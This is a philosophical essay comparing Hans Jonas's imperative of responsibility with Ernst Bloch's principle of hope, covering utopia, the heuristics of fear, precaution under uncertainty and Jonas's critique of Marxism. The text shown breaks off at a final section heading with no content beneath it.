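# Hans Jonas against Ernst Bloch: responsibility and hope in the ethics of technology

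## Bloch's case for hope and why Jonas wrote against it

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) and Ernst Bloch (1885–1977) were German-Jewish philosophers who fled the Nazis, spent years in the United States and made the future central to their thinking. Bloch held that the world contains real possibilities for a better life and that politics should pursue them. Jonas objected that modern technology has made this pursuit a threat to humanity's survival, and that averting that threat comes first. He named his main book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Principle of Responsibility") in answer to Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("The Principle of Hope"), and in its last chapter he attacked the Marxist utopia that Bloch defended.

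### The two authors and their books

Bloch opposed the First World War from the outset and lived mostly as a freelance essayist until he had to flee Germany in 1933. In exile he became a committed Marxist and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*, supported Stalin's show trials of 1937–38. But when he emigrated again in 1938, he chose the United States over the Soviet Union. He wrote most of *The Principle of Hope* there between 1938 and 1947, when he hardly spoke English and had little contact with American intellectuals.

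In 1949 Bloch went to teach at Leipzig, in the newly founded German Democratic Republic, and *The Principle of Hope* came out in three volumes in 1954, 1955 and 1959. East Germany was proud of him at first. His East Berlin publishers marked his seventieth birthday in 1955 with an anthology. Its dedication, which Schölzel (1991) reprints in *Ernst Bloch (1885-1977)*, praised a thinker of "optimism without illusion". Two years later the state forced him into retirement, and official Marxists declared his philosophy reactionary. He was on holiday in 1961 when he heard that the Berlin Wall was going up, and he stayed in West Germany. At Tübingen he gained new readers on the West German left. Rudi Dutschke, the best-known leader of the student movement, later mourned him as a "subversive philosopher".

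Jonas had studied with Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann, and made his name with work on ancient Gnosticism and the philosophy of biology. He taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He began the book around April 1972 (Nielsen-Sikora 2015, *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*), the year *The Limits to Growth*, a report on resource depletion, appeared. Jonas thought the public debate about such forecasts lacked a strong philosophy. He tried out his own in a lecture in Los Angeles that September and in a 1976 essay, "Responsibility Today", which discussed the economist Robert Heilbroner's *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect*. He published the book in German in 1979 and in English, as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984.

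### From daydreams to real possibilities

In *The Principle of Hope*, Bloch begins with the daydreams of ordinary people, which most philosophers ignore. The wish for a life without want runs through the whole work. Bloch considers hunger the main human drive, and a hungry person pictures food. The picture may be only an escape, or something a swindler can exploit. But in some daydreams, the dreamer also refuses to accept that hunger is simply how things are. Bloch calls this part of the daydream teachable, and much of his book is about educating it.

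Bloch treats fairytales, Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) and Karl Marx's work as versions of the same wish, each based on a better understanding of the world than the last. The wish first takes public form in fairytales, such as the one about a table that lays itself for whoever knows the words. More turned it into a plan for an island with no private property, where everyone works six hours a day and everyone has enough. Marx then asked what in the existing economy could lead to such a society.

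Theodor Adorno, the Frankfurt philosopher, compared Bloch's reasoning to the ontological proof, which derives God's existence from the idea of God. Bloch seems to move in the same way from the persistence of longing to a world full of unrealised possibilities. If he had no other support for that conclusion, the argument would fail, because even an old and widespread wish, such as the wish never to die, need not tell us anything about the world.

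Bloch replies that the wish alone is not enough, and that a hope deserves trust when what he calls the Not-Yet-Conscious in a person meets the Not-Yet-Become in the world. The Not-Yet-Conscious consists of thoughts that are only now emerging, as they do in youth, in creative work and in times of upheaval. Bloch contrasts it with Sigmund Freud's unconscious, which holds what a person once knew and has repressed. The Not-Yet-Become consists of conditions that are forming but incomplete.

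This requires a stricter notion of possibility than the everyday one, and Bloch distinguishes several levels. At the weakest level, anything that one can think without contradiction is possible, so a life without want was always possible in that sense. Real possibility, the strongest level, means that some of the conditions already exist and that people can supply the rest. Industrial production changed the status of More's island because feeding everyone with the means at hand became conceivable. *Utopie mezi realitou a možností*, Bierhanzl and Ort's Czech introduction to Bloch, quotes a passage in which he warns against isolating either of two factors, a subjective one, the power to turn things round, and an objective one, the world's capacity to change within its laws.

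This rests on Bloch's general thesis of not-yet-being. He changes the usual form of a judgement, "S is P", to "S is not yet P", meaning that human beings, and matter too, are still becoming what they can be. He accuses nearly all earlier philosophers of treating reality as finished. Plato made knowledge a kind of remembering, and even Hegel, who saw everything as process, had that process return to its starting point.

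For Bloch, however, an unfinished world does not guarantee a good outcome, though some readers take him for a believer in progress. He thinks history can still end in fulfilment, which he calls the All, or in Nothing. He dismisses automatic faith in progress as another form of passivity, because those who hold it treat the future as already decided, which leaves nobody anything to do.

### Concrete utopia and educated hope

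For Bloch, Marxism connects the wish for a life without want to the conditions for fulfilling it. More's island is an abstract utopia in Bloch's sense because it could not be reached from the England of 1516. A concrete utopia grows out of tendencies already at work, and Bloch believed that only Marx had shown how to find them. He divides Marxism into a cold stream and a warm stream. The cold stream is the analysis of what an economy can produce, who owns it, and who gains from leaving things as they are. This analysis shows how far abundance is feasible and who stands in the way. The warm stream is the imagination and moral resolve that move people to pursue it.

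Bierhanzl and Ort argue that Bloch relies on the cold stream to separate serious hopes from idle ones, yet takes its Marxist analysis for granted and never quite defines it. They quote the critic Claus Grossner, who complained in 1970 that Bloch needs a notion of the false "not yet" and gives no testable criterion for it. This is a serious problem because Bloch's distinction between concrete and abstract utopia depends on telling the two kinds of hope apart. Bloch's own record also weakens his case, since he saw through Hitler's promises early but supported the Moscow trials.

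Bloch also looks for evidence outside economics. His term *Vor-Schein*, or pre-appearance, plays on *Schein*, the German word for semblance or illusion. A work of art is an illusion, but in Bloch's view it can show in advance something that people have not yet achieved. He compares art to a laboratory in which the artist takes characters and situations further than life has so far taken them, to a blissful or terrible end. Myths and past events can work in the same way. The legend of a Golden Age placed a life without want in a lost past, and oppressed peoples moved it into the future as a messianic promise. Bloch thinks that promise can still be fulfilled, so he speaks of a future in the past.

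All this should produce an attitude Bloch calls educated hope, or *docta spes*, a term that echoes the "learned ignorance" of the fifteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Cusa. Bloch gave his best account of it in November 1961, three months after the Berlin Wall went up, when he opened his teaching at Tübingen with a lecture on whether hope can be disappointed. He said that of course it can, and told of a man who sold home-made banknotes for cash, payable on Judgement Day in the currency of the Kingdom of God. He called this a model of the fraud of Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich. But well-founded hope can fail too, and Schölzel stresses that for Bloch it must be able to, or it would be mere confidence. When a person with educated hope fails, they change their route but keep the goal, which Bloch states in Marx's words: to overturn all conditions in which a human being is degraded, enslaved,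 abandoned or despised.

This is the strongest form of Bloch's case for hope. He does not promise a happy ending, and he can answer critics who cite the failures of earlier utopias.

### What technology changed, according to Jonas

Jonas opens his 1972 lecture *Technology and Responsibility* with a chorus about technology from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The singers marvel at human beings, who cross the winter sea, trap birds and fish, and wear away the earth with their ploughs. Yet the singers also call the earth deathless and unwearied. It seemed to them that human beings could take what they liked from nature without upsetting it.

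Jonas thinks all earlier ethics fits this picture. Nature needed no human care, so dealing with it called for cleverness, and morality applied only within the city, among people alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" is a typical rule. An act's good or harm appeared soon and close by, and nobody held a person responsible for the remote effects of something well meant and well done. Kant could therefore say that ordinary intelligence is enough to know one's duty.

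Jonas's thesis oversimplifies the history. Plato, for one, knew that land can wear out, since he describes in the *Critias* how the hills of Attica had lost their soil. Jonas partly guards against this objection by speaking of human inroads into nature "as seen by himself", meaning by man. The thesis is more defensible as a claim about scale, and the rest of his argument depends only on that claim.

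Jonas argues that technology has broken each of the old limits. The whole planet's biosphere has proved vulnerable, and he leaves open whether it has a moral claim of its own, apart from its use to human beings. The time span has also grown. Effects add up and many are irreversible, so each generation acts in a situation its predecessors never faced, and past experience is a poor guide. Ethics must now deal with the sum of what millions of people do, rather than one neighbour's dealings with another, and this makes it a matter of public policy.

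Human beings have also become objects of their own technology. Drugs and electrodes can control their behaviour, and genetic design may follow. In all these cases, people's ability to act exceeds their ability to foresee the consequences. Jonas concludes that people now have a duty to know those consequences, that they can never fully meet it, and that admitting this is part of ethics. He proposes a new imperative for this situation, which is to keep genuine human life possible on earth.

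### The Baconian ideal and the drift towards utopia

In the 1979 book, Jonas calls the programme behind this growth of power the Baconian ideal, after the English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626). Its aim is to gain power over nature through knowledge and use that power to improve human life. Bacon's *New Atlantis* describes an island with a research college that aims at "the effecting of all things possible". Bloch mentions *New Atlantis* with approval and regrets that philosophers had overlooked the hopes contained in technology.

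Jonas fears the success of Bacon's programme, which has brought more goods per person and more people, both of which increase the demand on the earth. Success also makes the programme hard to stop, because people must keep inventing just to maintain the artificial environment, and the rewards of each invention encourage the next. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, lists the other forces that Jonas saw driving it: competition, population growth, the wish for political control, and a "quasi-utopian" vision of an ever better life.

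Jonas sees a utopian drift in technology even where nobody professes a utopia. Utopian writers could once imagine changing the whole human condition without doing harm, because no one had the means to carry out such changes. Technology now produces changes of that size as a by-product of ordinary aims. His example is ageing. Suppose that biologists learn to slow it and that everyone gets the treatment, which seems the only just course. Births must then fall in proportion, or the population will grow without limit. In the extreme case, which Jonas does not expect, a society that abolished death would also have to abolish procreation, and would consist of old acquaintances with no young people. Doctors and patients would have changed the human condition while seeking only longer lives.

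Jonas thinks nobody has the wisdom to choose well between such outcomes. His argument applies to both capitalist and socialist countries. But Marxists openly made a goal of what others were drifting into, and of the Marxists, Bloch had given that goal its most ambitious philosophical form. Nielsen-Sikora also cites the Cold War as a motive, and finds it unsurprising that Jonas chose such a prominent opponent.

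### Why the two positions collide

Both men complain that their predecessors neglected the future. Bloch tells the story that Varro forgot the future tense in his first attempt at a Latin grammar, and he thinks philosophy still has not corrected the omission. Jonas finds that traditional ethics deals only with people who are alive at the same time. They also agree that the outcome of history is open and could be ruin.

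Bloch and Jonas both see the future as open, but they disagree about what people living now should do about it. Bloch sees a reason to act, since the missing conditions of a better life will not appear by themselves. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls questionable, he even allows people to sacrifice lesser ideals for a time to the highest one, the classless society, though he draws back from this elsewhere. Jonas takes the same openness as a reason for restraint, because he thinks people who cannot know where a course of action finally leads should hesitate to take it.

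Bloch and Jonas also disagree about the emotions. Bloch ranks hope above fear, which he considers passive. Jonas remarks in the lecture that fear is often the best substitute for virtue, but he doubts that it can guard against distant dangers, because they frighten nobody. In the book he tries to solve this problem with the heuristics of fear, the deliberate imagining of what people stand to lose.

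The hardest question between Bloch and Jonas is whether people can always learn from failure. For Bloch, educated hope improves through disappointment, which works as long as each failure leaves people able to try again. Followers of Thomas More, for example, could found a commune, watch it collapse and think again. Jonas claims that some technological failures will not leave that chance, because the damage accumulates and may destroy the conditions for any further attempt. If he is right about even a few technologies, Bloch's answer to disappointment does not cover them. But restraint would also harm people who still live in want, because they would have to wait longer for their lives to improve. Bloch would surely have pressed this point, but he died two years before Jonas's book appeared.

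## How Jonas decides under uncertainty

### What the imperative demands

Jonas (1979) states the imperative of responsibility in four ways in *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of his book. People should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. Put negatively, those effects must not destroy the future possibility of such life. Put more simply, people should not endanger the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely. In the fourth version, they should include the future integrity of human beings in what they will when they choose now. The German text, excerpted in Universität Wien's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, has *echt* for "genuine". The word is important because Jonas wants human beings to remain capable of freedom and moral judgement as well as to survive.

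Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a person may act only on a rule that they could also will as a universal law. A lying promise fails this test, because nobody would believe promises if everyone made them falsely. Jonas objects that the test detects only contradictions. A person can, without contradiction, want humanity to end one day, or make people happy now in a way that causes misery later. Achilles was entitled to choose a short and glorious life for himself, but Jonas denies that one generation may make that choice for all later ones.

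Jonas considers only one of Kant's formulas. Kant also forbade using people merely as means, and a Kantian could invoke this rule against a generation that ruins the lives of its successors. The rule would protect people who are going to exist, but it would not require that there be future people, which is the duty Jonas wants to establish.

Kant's test also concerns an individual who, when choosing, imagines what would happen if everyone did the same. Jonas addresses his imperative mainly to public policy, where nobody has to imagine this because millions of people do act alike. He admits that the duty to people who do not yet exist is hard to justify, perhaps impossible without religion, and at first he assumes it.

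### Fear as a way of finding out what matters

The imperative does not specify what makes a human life genuine, so Jonas proposes to find out through the heuristics of fear. He thinks people usually learn what they value when something violates it. They would not know the worth of truthfulness if nobody lied, for example, or praise peace without knowing war. He also thinks evils are easier to recognise than goods, and that people disagree about them less. He concludes that moral philosophers should "consult our fears prior to our wishes", as quoted in English in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015).

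Nobody has yet suffered the distant effects of technology, so Jonas infers a duty to picture them using the best available science, and a further duty to let that picture move us. Thomas Hobbes could base his political philosophy on the fear of violent death because people feel that fear without encouragement, but they have to cultivate fear for strangers who will live centuries from now.

The imagined future need not be a reliable prediction. Jonas recommends Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society that breeds and drugs its members into contentment. Readers who recoil from it discover that they value something besides contentment, whether or not such a society will ever exist. Jonas similarly argues that if later generations had lost their dignity and were perfectly satisfied, their failure to complain would be the worst charge against us.

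A duty to be afraid is an odd idea, since people cannot become afraid at will. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, takes the duty to cover only what people can control, which is where they direct their imagination. For example, a driver who once narrowly avoided a collision can recall it when approaching the same intersection. The demand makes sense on this reading, but Ferguson still has doubts about it. Some people may respond to reasons without being frightened, and fear can paralyse. Jonas also fails to specify who should be afraid and how much, so his demand seems to apply even to children.

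A more basic worry is that fear is often mistaken. Someone who recoils from organ transplants learns something about their own attachments, but not whether transplants are wrong. Jonas partly concedes this when he writes that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear, and he calls fear a useful "first word" in the search for the good. Franzini Tibaldeo adds that Jonas never meant to derive the imperative from fear. The heuristics of fear is therefore best understood as a way to identify things that may deserve protection, but protecting them still needs some other justification.

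### Why the forecast of disaster counts for more

Long-range forecasts are unreliable because the biosphere and society are too complex to calculate, people are unpredictable, and nobody can know a future invention in advance. This does not harm Jonas's search for principles, but it matters a great deal in politics, which he calls the weakest part of his system. Anyone who wants a project to go ahead can pick the most favourable forecast, or argue that too little is known to justify giving up a sure benefit and that there will be time to deal with any trouble later.

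Jonas treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Under his rule, the priority of the bad prognosis, a forecast of disaster counts for more than a forecast of benefit when the stakes are high enough. Nielsen-Sikora cites Jonas's later Latin formula for the rule, *in dubio pro malo* (when in doubt, go by the bad forecast). Jonas offers three grounds for it.

Jonas compares the odds of a large, untried venture to those of a shot at a target, which can hit in only one way but miss in countless ways. Evolution can survive its misses because it takes small steps and never risks everything at once. Modern technology compresses those steps into a few enormous ones and leaves little time to correct mistakes. The target comparison is weaker than it looks, since it fits blind shots, whereas engineers aim. But the point about correction does not depend on it, because even a skilled engineer should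 take more care when a mistake can't be undone.

Jonas also appeals to the momentum of technical developments. He writes that people are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second. This is an overstatement, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, decades after industry had come to rely on them. Still, reversing course was harder than never starting would have been, and that is enough to justify paying attention early.

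Jonas's remaining reason is the worth of what evolution has produced. Human beings can recognise truth, judge values and act freely. Anyone who proposes to redesign them relies on these capacities, and so cannot consistently call this inheritance worthless and gamble with it as if they had nothing to lose. He thinks the possible loss is infinite and the possible gain finite. This is a good reason to protect the capacity to judge, but it gives little reason to leave everything else about human beings alone, because a person can trust their judgement and still want to be rid of a hereditary disease.

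Jonas describes the resulting rule as a reversal of René Descartes, who treated whatever he could doubt as false in order to find something certain. Jonas wants decision-makers to treat a doubtful but possible disaster as certain, if it is of the right kind. They don't have to believe that the disaster will happen, so a minister who thinks it quite unlikely could still have to decide as though it were coming.

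### What people may stake on a gamble

The principle behind this rule comes from Jonas's discussion of gambling. Strictly speaking, nobody may stake what belongs to someone else. But nobody could live by that, since almost everything people do puts others' interests at risk. Jonas therefore forbids only recklessness, such as risking something important to others for a trivial end.

Jonas is stricter about risking everything that others have, above all their lives. Nobody may do this for personal advantage, or even to save their own life. A statesman may sometimes do it on a nation's behalf, by going to war when its whole future is in danger. Jonas allows this only to escape a terrible future, not to win a magnificent one, because he thinks people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

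This is why he treats averting evil differently from seeking improvement, and why he does not extend the statesman's excuse to the great ventures of technology. In his view, their promoters want to improve on what people already have, not to save what exists or remove something intolerable. This is hard to accept as a general description, since a new crop that ends a famine does remove something intolerable. People in want, whom Bloch had in mind, could claim the excuse for many technologies that seem like luxuries to someone in New York.

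Jonas allows no excuse for gambling with humanity's existence in pursuit of something else. A statesman who risks his nation knows that there will still be people on earth if he loses, and he can presume that his own people would consent. Future generations cannot consent to their own non-existence, and Jonas thinks their consent would not count anyway, since humanity has no right to commit suicide. His axiom, as quoted in English in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, is that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be a stake. He compares the choice to medicine. An individual patient may accept a promising cure that could kill, but humanity should make do with imperfect palliatives.

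This reasoning resembles Blaise Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that a person should give up the brief pleasures of this life for a chance of eternal bliss, because they would lose little if there were no afterlife and gain infinitely if there were one. Jonas objects that even a short life is infinitely more than nothing, so Pascal stakes something infinite on a bare possibility. Jonas's own rule forbids bets that could end in nothing, and he regards following it as a duty, whereas Pascal calculates his own advantage. But Jonas is closer to Pascal than he admits, because he weighs an infinite loss against finite gains, which also makes the odds irrelevant.

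### A worked example

Suppose a government can approve a project with a 99% chance of a gain worth 100 units and a 1% chance of ruin. Refusing changes nothing and counts as zero. The government could decide by expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. It could also use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or it could follow Jonas.

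Suppose first that ruin means a flooded valley. The farmers get out in time and the land recovers within twenty years, but the loss is 1,000 units. The expected value of the project is 99 minus 10, or 89, so a government that goes by expected value approves it. A government that follows maximin refuses, because losing 1,000 is worse than losing nothing, and it would still refuse if the risk were one in a million. Jonas's rule does not apply to a loss of this size. The government must not be reckless with the farmers' interests, but it can approve the project, so here Jonas is less cautious than maximin.

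If ruin means the end of humanity, the government must put a number on that loss to calculate the project's expected value. With a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected value is minus 9,901 and the government refuses. With a loss of only 5,000, it is plus 49 and the government approves. Even with the larger figure, the government would approve if the risk fell below about one in 10,000. Under Jonas's rule, it refuses in all these cases, provided the danger is serious. It also refuses in all of them under maximin.

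Finally, suppose that refusing the project also carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, perhaps because the project would have protected people against another danger.

| Case | Expected value | Maximin | Jonas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded valley, loss of 1,000 | Approve | Refuse | Does not apply; approval allowed |
| End of humanity, loss of 1,000,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same, with a 1% risk from refusing too | Approve, by 99 units | Tie | Forbids both options |

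Jonas's rule gives no guidance in this last case. He might appeal to his exception for the statesman, which allows people to risk everything to try to save what they cannot do without. The exception would apply if refusing the project carried a 20% risk of disaster and going ahead carried a 1% risk, because the project would then be a rescue. But a government has to compare the two probabilities to know this, and it cannot do so if it treats every possible disaster as certain.

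An obvious repair is to choose the option least likely to end humanity and, when the risks are equal, the one with greater ordinary benefits. The government would then approve the project if it posed no greater risk than the alternative. This rule keeps much of what Jonas wanted, though he does not propose it in this chapter. But it depends on probability estimates, which he thought nobody could supply for the distant future.

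### Three objections

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the problem of two-sided risk in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He was criticizing the precautionary principle, the family of legal and policy rules for acting against serious harm before it is certain, but his argument also applies to Jonas. Sunstein argues that strong forms of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal and so add to climate change. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

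The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of criticism in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) by limiting the principle to the conditions under which John Rawls considered maximin reasonable: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. When refusal might also end in catastrophe, the cautious option guarantees nothing worth having, so the principle does not apply and cannot forbid everything. Sunstein himself accepts a limited principle against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

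Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction by covering fewer cases. It would not apply to the worked example, because there the government knows the odds. Jonas forbids the gamble with humanity whether or not anyone knows them. A defender of Jonas could adopt Gardiner's conditions, but would then need another rule for a known risk of 1%, and the repaired rule above seems the best candidate.

Another objection is that almost anything could conceivably end in disaster, so if a bare possibility is enough, an inventive opponent can stop any project. Jonas anticipates this objection and gives priority only to serious, well-founded possibilities of catastrophe, not to fearful fantasies. Gardiner likewise requires that the outcomes considered be realistic.

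This reply is right, but it needs a standard of evidence, which Jonas does not supply. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. That is a good reason to call the fear unfounded, but only because it shows that the disaster is extremely unlikely. Jonas therefore needs rough judgements of likelihood to decide which dangers fall under his rule, even if he ignores likelihood afterwards.

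The last objection concerns the duty that humanity exist. Jonas cannot base this duty on the rights of future people, because people who do not exist have no claim to come into existence. The duty must therefore correspond to nobody's right, and he looks for its basis in metaphysics. Critics reply that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

Jonas starts from purpose in living nature. Organisms pursue ends, and he argues that even an organ such as the stomach has a purpose that no human gave it. He then claims that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, so a world containing it is better than nothing at all. Franzini Tibaldeo calls this the "ontological axiom" of Jonas's ethics. Only human beings can take responsibility for anything, so responsibility would disappear if they did. Jonas therefore makes its continued possibility the first thing people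 are responsible for.

Jonas's model case is the newborn infant. A baby that nobody feeds will die, and Jonas thinks anyone who sees this also sees that they ought to help. He believes an "ought" is plainly present in an "is" in this case. He replies to those who call this a fallacy that they find no values in nature because they have already assumed a picture of nature without values, borrowed from the sciences. Schmidt (2017) defends him in the same way, arguing that the separation of facts from values itself rests on a judgement about values.

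That reply shows that Jonas's critics have assumptions of their own, but not that his are true. If an organism has purposes, some things are good or bad for it, but it does not follow that the world is better for containing organisms. The example of the infant also establishes less than Jonas needs. The infant already exists and needs help, and Jonas himself insists that a duty to care for children differs from a duty to bring them into the world. A critic can accept the first duty and still deny that there must always be children.

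The priority of the bad prognosis does not depend entirely on this step. A disaster that ended humanity would also kill everyone then alive, and most moral theories condemn that. Jonas also grants that a simpler argument may be enough in practice, namely that there will be people later and they will be entitled to blame us if we have ruined their world. People who accept only these arguments can still refuse most of the gambles he forbids. They would disagree with him about a generation that freely decided to have no children. They would also have to treat the end of humanity as one very great harm among others, so they could accept a risk of it if the probability were small enough.

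## What Jonas objected to in Bloch, and how Bloch's defenders answer

### Why Jonas wrote so long a critique

Valverde (2020), in *Utopismo e Antiutopismo, em Bloch e Jonas*, counts twenty-two pages of Jonas's book that refer to Bloch and thirteen that refer to Marx. Jonas writes that such a long critique would be excessive if Marxist utopia were not an extreme version of where technical progress is already pushing the whole world.

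In his fifth chapter, Jonas credits Marxists with some apparent advantages in a time of scarcity, such as producing for need instead of profit, according to Hans-Martin Gerlach's account in Neuhaus and Seidel's *Ernst Blochs Leipziger Jahre* (2001). Jonas could even accept a classless society as a sober condition of survival. He turned against Marxism because its followers wanted something grander. In his view, they had adopted the Baconian ideal, had an almost religious faith in technology, and treated nature as material for completing the unfinished human being. He called utopia Marxism's "noblest and therefore most dangerous temptation".

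Boyer (2014) finds this critique problematic in *The Ethics of Hans Jonas against (Marxist) Utopia* because it seems to rest on Martin Heidegger's concept of technology, although Jonas's ethics centres on a philosophy of life. Heidegger held that modern people have come to see the whole world as a stock of resources. A reader who rejects that idea may well doubt that technology as such leads towards utopia. But Jonas also has objections that do not depend on Heidegger, and the most concrete is about food and energy.

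### What the earth can supply

Jonas begins from the Marxist aim of satisfying everyone's needs. He thinks this could be done only with machines on an enormous scale, so he asks how much nature can bear. As Nielsen-Sikora recounts, Jonas points out that intensive farming was already salting and eroding the soil and destroying forests. He adds that raw materials and energy would run short, and that their use would affect the whole planet. He compares solar with nuclear power at some length and does not want people to think he opposes all technical progress.

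Jonas's most far-reaching point is about the heat that all production gives off. Suárez Muller (2023) explains in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism* that Jonas meant this heat, not the greenhouse effect. Because of it, even an economy without greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet if it kept growing.

A rough calculation supports him. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, which adds a negligible amount of heat, about 0.04 watts per square metre of the earth's surface. But if energy use grew by 2% a year, it would be a hundred times as large after about 230 years, and the heat would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solar panels largely avoid this, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. Jonas's argument therefore works best against endless growth based on nuclear power, including fusion.

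Nuclear power excited Bloch. He wrote in *The Principle of Hope* that a few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium would be enough to make the Sahara and the Gobi disappear and to turn Greenland into a Riviera. But the same book also complains that existing technology stands in nature like an occupying army in enemy territory. Bloch wanted an alliance technology (*Allianztechnik*) that would work with tendencies in nature instead of overpowering them. He took from Marx the hope that humanity would become more natural and nature more human.

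Jonas thought that making nature more human meant subjecting all of it to human purposes. In Gerlach's paraphrase, people would end up in one vast, dreary cultivated landscape and feel less free. Bloch's defenders can reply that this describes technology that acts as an occupying army in nature, not technology allied with nature. But Bloch gives no rule for telling the two apart. A farmer who plants clover to restore the soil is plausibly working with nature, but it is hard to see how someone melting Greenland's ice could be.

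Valverde defends the Marxists on historical grounds. The capitalist West had adopted Bacon's programme centuries before the Soviet Union existed, and Friedrich Engels was already describing what machines did to English workers in the 1840s. This is a fair correction if Jonas means to single out Marxists. But he accuses capitalists of the same pursuit of abundance, and a power station gives off the same amount of heat under capitalist or socialist ownership.

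Suárez Muller has a better reply. He concedes that Bloch thinks only of human needs, but denies that every utopian must. His example is Ernest Callenbach's novel *Ecotopia*, published in 1975, four years before Jonas's book. Its citizens live simply in a breakaway state in the American Northwest, where they recycle their materials, accept smaller harvests and let the forests grow back. The novel shows that a utopia need not promise abundance, though fiction cannot establish that such an economy would feed a large population.

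Bloch's basic wish doesn't require limitless abundance either. He starts from hunger, and people need only so much food. Jonas's objection defeats the plan for the Sahara and any hope of endless growth, but the earth might still be able to feed everyone.

Jonas, like Bloch, wanted people to have enough. He finds a moral duty in a cynical-sounding line from Bertolt Brecht's *Threepenny Opera*, that food comes first and then morality. Jonas reasons that starving people are in no position to live morally, so others must help to end their hunger. He and Bloch disagree about what should come afterwards.

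### Whether a life of leisure would be worth living

Jonas thinks that even if machines could supply everyone without harming the earth, people would still be badly off, because nobody would need their work. Bloch had looked forward to this situation. He noticed that many people do what they care about only in their hobbies, and he saw the hobby as a private dream of work that feels like leisure. He thought that in a classless society people could spend their lives on such activities. He called this active leisure and distinguished it from idleness.

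Jonas replies that a hobby changes when it becomes the main business of life. People enjoy it now because they turn to it freely from other duties. If they had nothing else to do, they would lose that spontaneity and know that nothing depended on the result. Jonas describes the pretence taking on a ghostly unreality, followed by a weariness with life that would first spoil people's pleasure in the hobby. He grants that most people might still be content, but this troubles him even more, since he thinks they would have lost their dignity along with their contact with reality.

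A disagreement about freedom lies behind this. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the realm of freedom begins only where labour imposed by necessity ends. Jonas thinks freedom exists only in dealing with necessity, so a person who faced no obstacles would not be free.

Valverde suspects that Jonas really objects to leisure for everybody. Philosophers have praised leisure since antiquity, and Bloch wanted everyone to have what a few had enjoyed. Valverde adds that leisure in this sense is the opposite of programmed entertainment. Valverde's reply is a good one, because Jonas would hardly say that Aristotle lost his dignity by not having to plough. Aristotle treated philosophy as a serious occupation even though he did not earn his living from it.

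Jonas is right that people want what they do to matter, but it can matter without being economically necessary. Someone who looks after a dying friend is not pretending, and still would not be if machines grew all the food. Nielsen-Sikora notes that Jonas sets friendship and caring love against Bloch's utopia, but people with more free time would have more opportunity for both.

Jonas's argument is therefore an objection to a world in which nobody needs anybody, but not to shorter working hours. Bloch's remarks on hobbies do too little to rule out such a world. Herbert Marcuse wanted to reduce working time until labour no longer stood in the way of human development. Jonas quotes him in a footnote and calls such ideas a delirium. But Marcuse's demand, at least in this form, would leave people with some necessary work and with one another.

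### Whether genuine human beings have existed yet

Jonas's most philosophical objection is to not-yet-being, Bloch's thesis that humanity and the world are unfinished. Marx had called all history so far the prehistory of human society, and Jonas takes Bloch to mean that the true human being has never existed except as a dream. On this reading, past lives are only a pre-appearance of something better, and only people looking back from the classless society can see even that meaning in them.

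Jonas answers that the genuine human being has always existed, "in his greatness and wretchedness, his happiness and his torment". He thinks people can learn from the past what human beings are and can be. Every age leads to a later one, but some things in it are also fulfilments in their own right. Jonas suspects that a human being without this ambiguity would have to be a creature that social engineers had trained to behave well and feel well.

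Bloch has a good answer to this last suspicion. *Thinking and behaving “Otherwise”* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2019) discusses a 1964 conversation in which Bloch and Adorno agreed that nobody should depict utopia. Adorno compared this to the biblical ban on graven images. Bloch added that anyone who portrays utopia as achieved, even in instalments, deceives people about how far away it is. Bloch therefore had no finished design for a new human being that engineers could carry out.

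Bloch can also say that he honours the past. A failed peasant revolt still interests him centuries later because the rebels wanted something that nobody has yet achieved. He thinks they should be remembered for this, though historians who record only what succeeded would leave them out. Still, he values them mainly for what they anticipated. He has less to say about a person who lived decently, loved their children and wanted nothing new, and Jonas is right to insist that such a life was complete.

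A weaker reading of not-yet-being avoids the problem. On this reading, people have always been fully human, but the conditions in which all of them could live accordingly do not yet exist. Bloch's political aim of ending degradation supports this reading, because degradation is a wrong only if its victims already have a dignity to violate. A defender of Bloch should therefore accept Jonas's point about genuine humanity and give up the stronger language about a human being who is still to come.

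Jonas also needs some idea of what people are not yet. Franzini Tibaldeo draws on Jonas's earlier philosophy of biology, which describes the human being as an animal that makes images. People can picture things as other than they are, and Jonas named this freedom as the source of both illusion and "creative utopia". They also measure themselves against an image of what a human being should be. Franzini Tibaldeo concludes that people need utopia in this sense to preserve their humanity. This stretches the word "utopia", since imagining a better life is much less than believing in a final one. But he is right that Jonas could not object to imagining a better life, because Jonas's own heuristics of fear depends on the same ability.

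### Whether belief in a final good leads to violence

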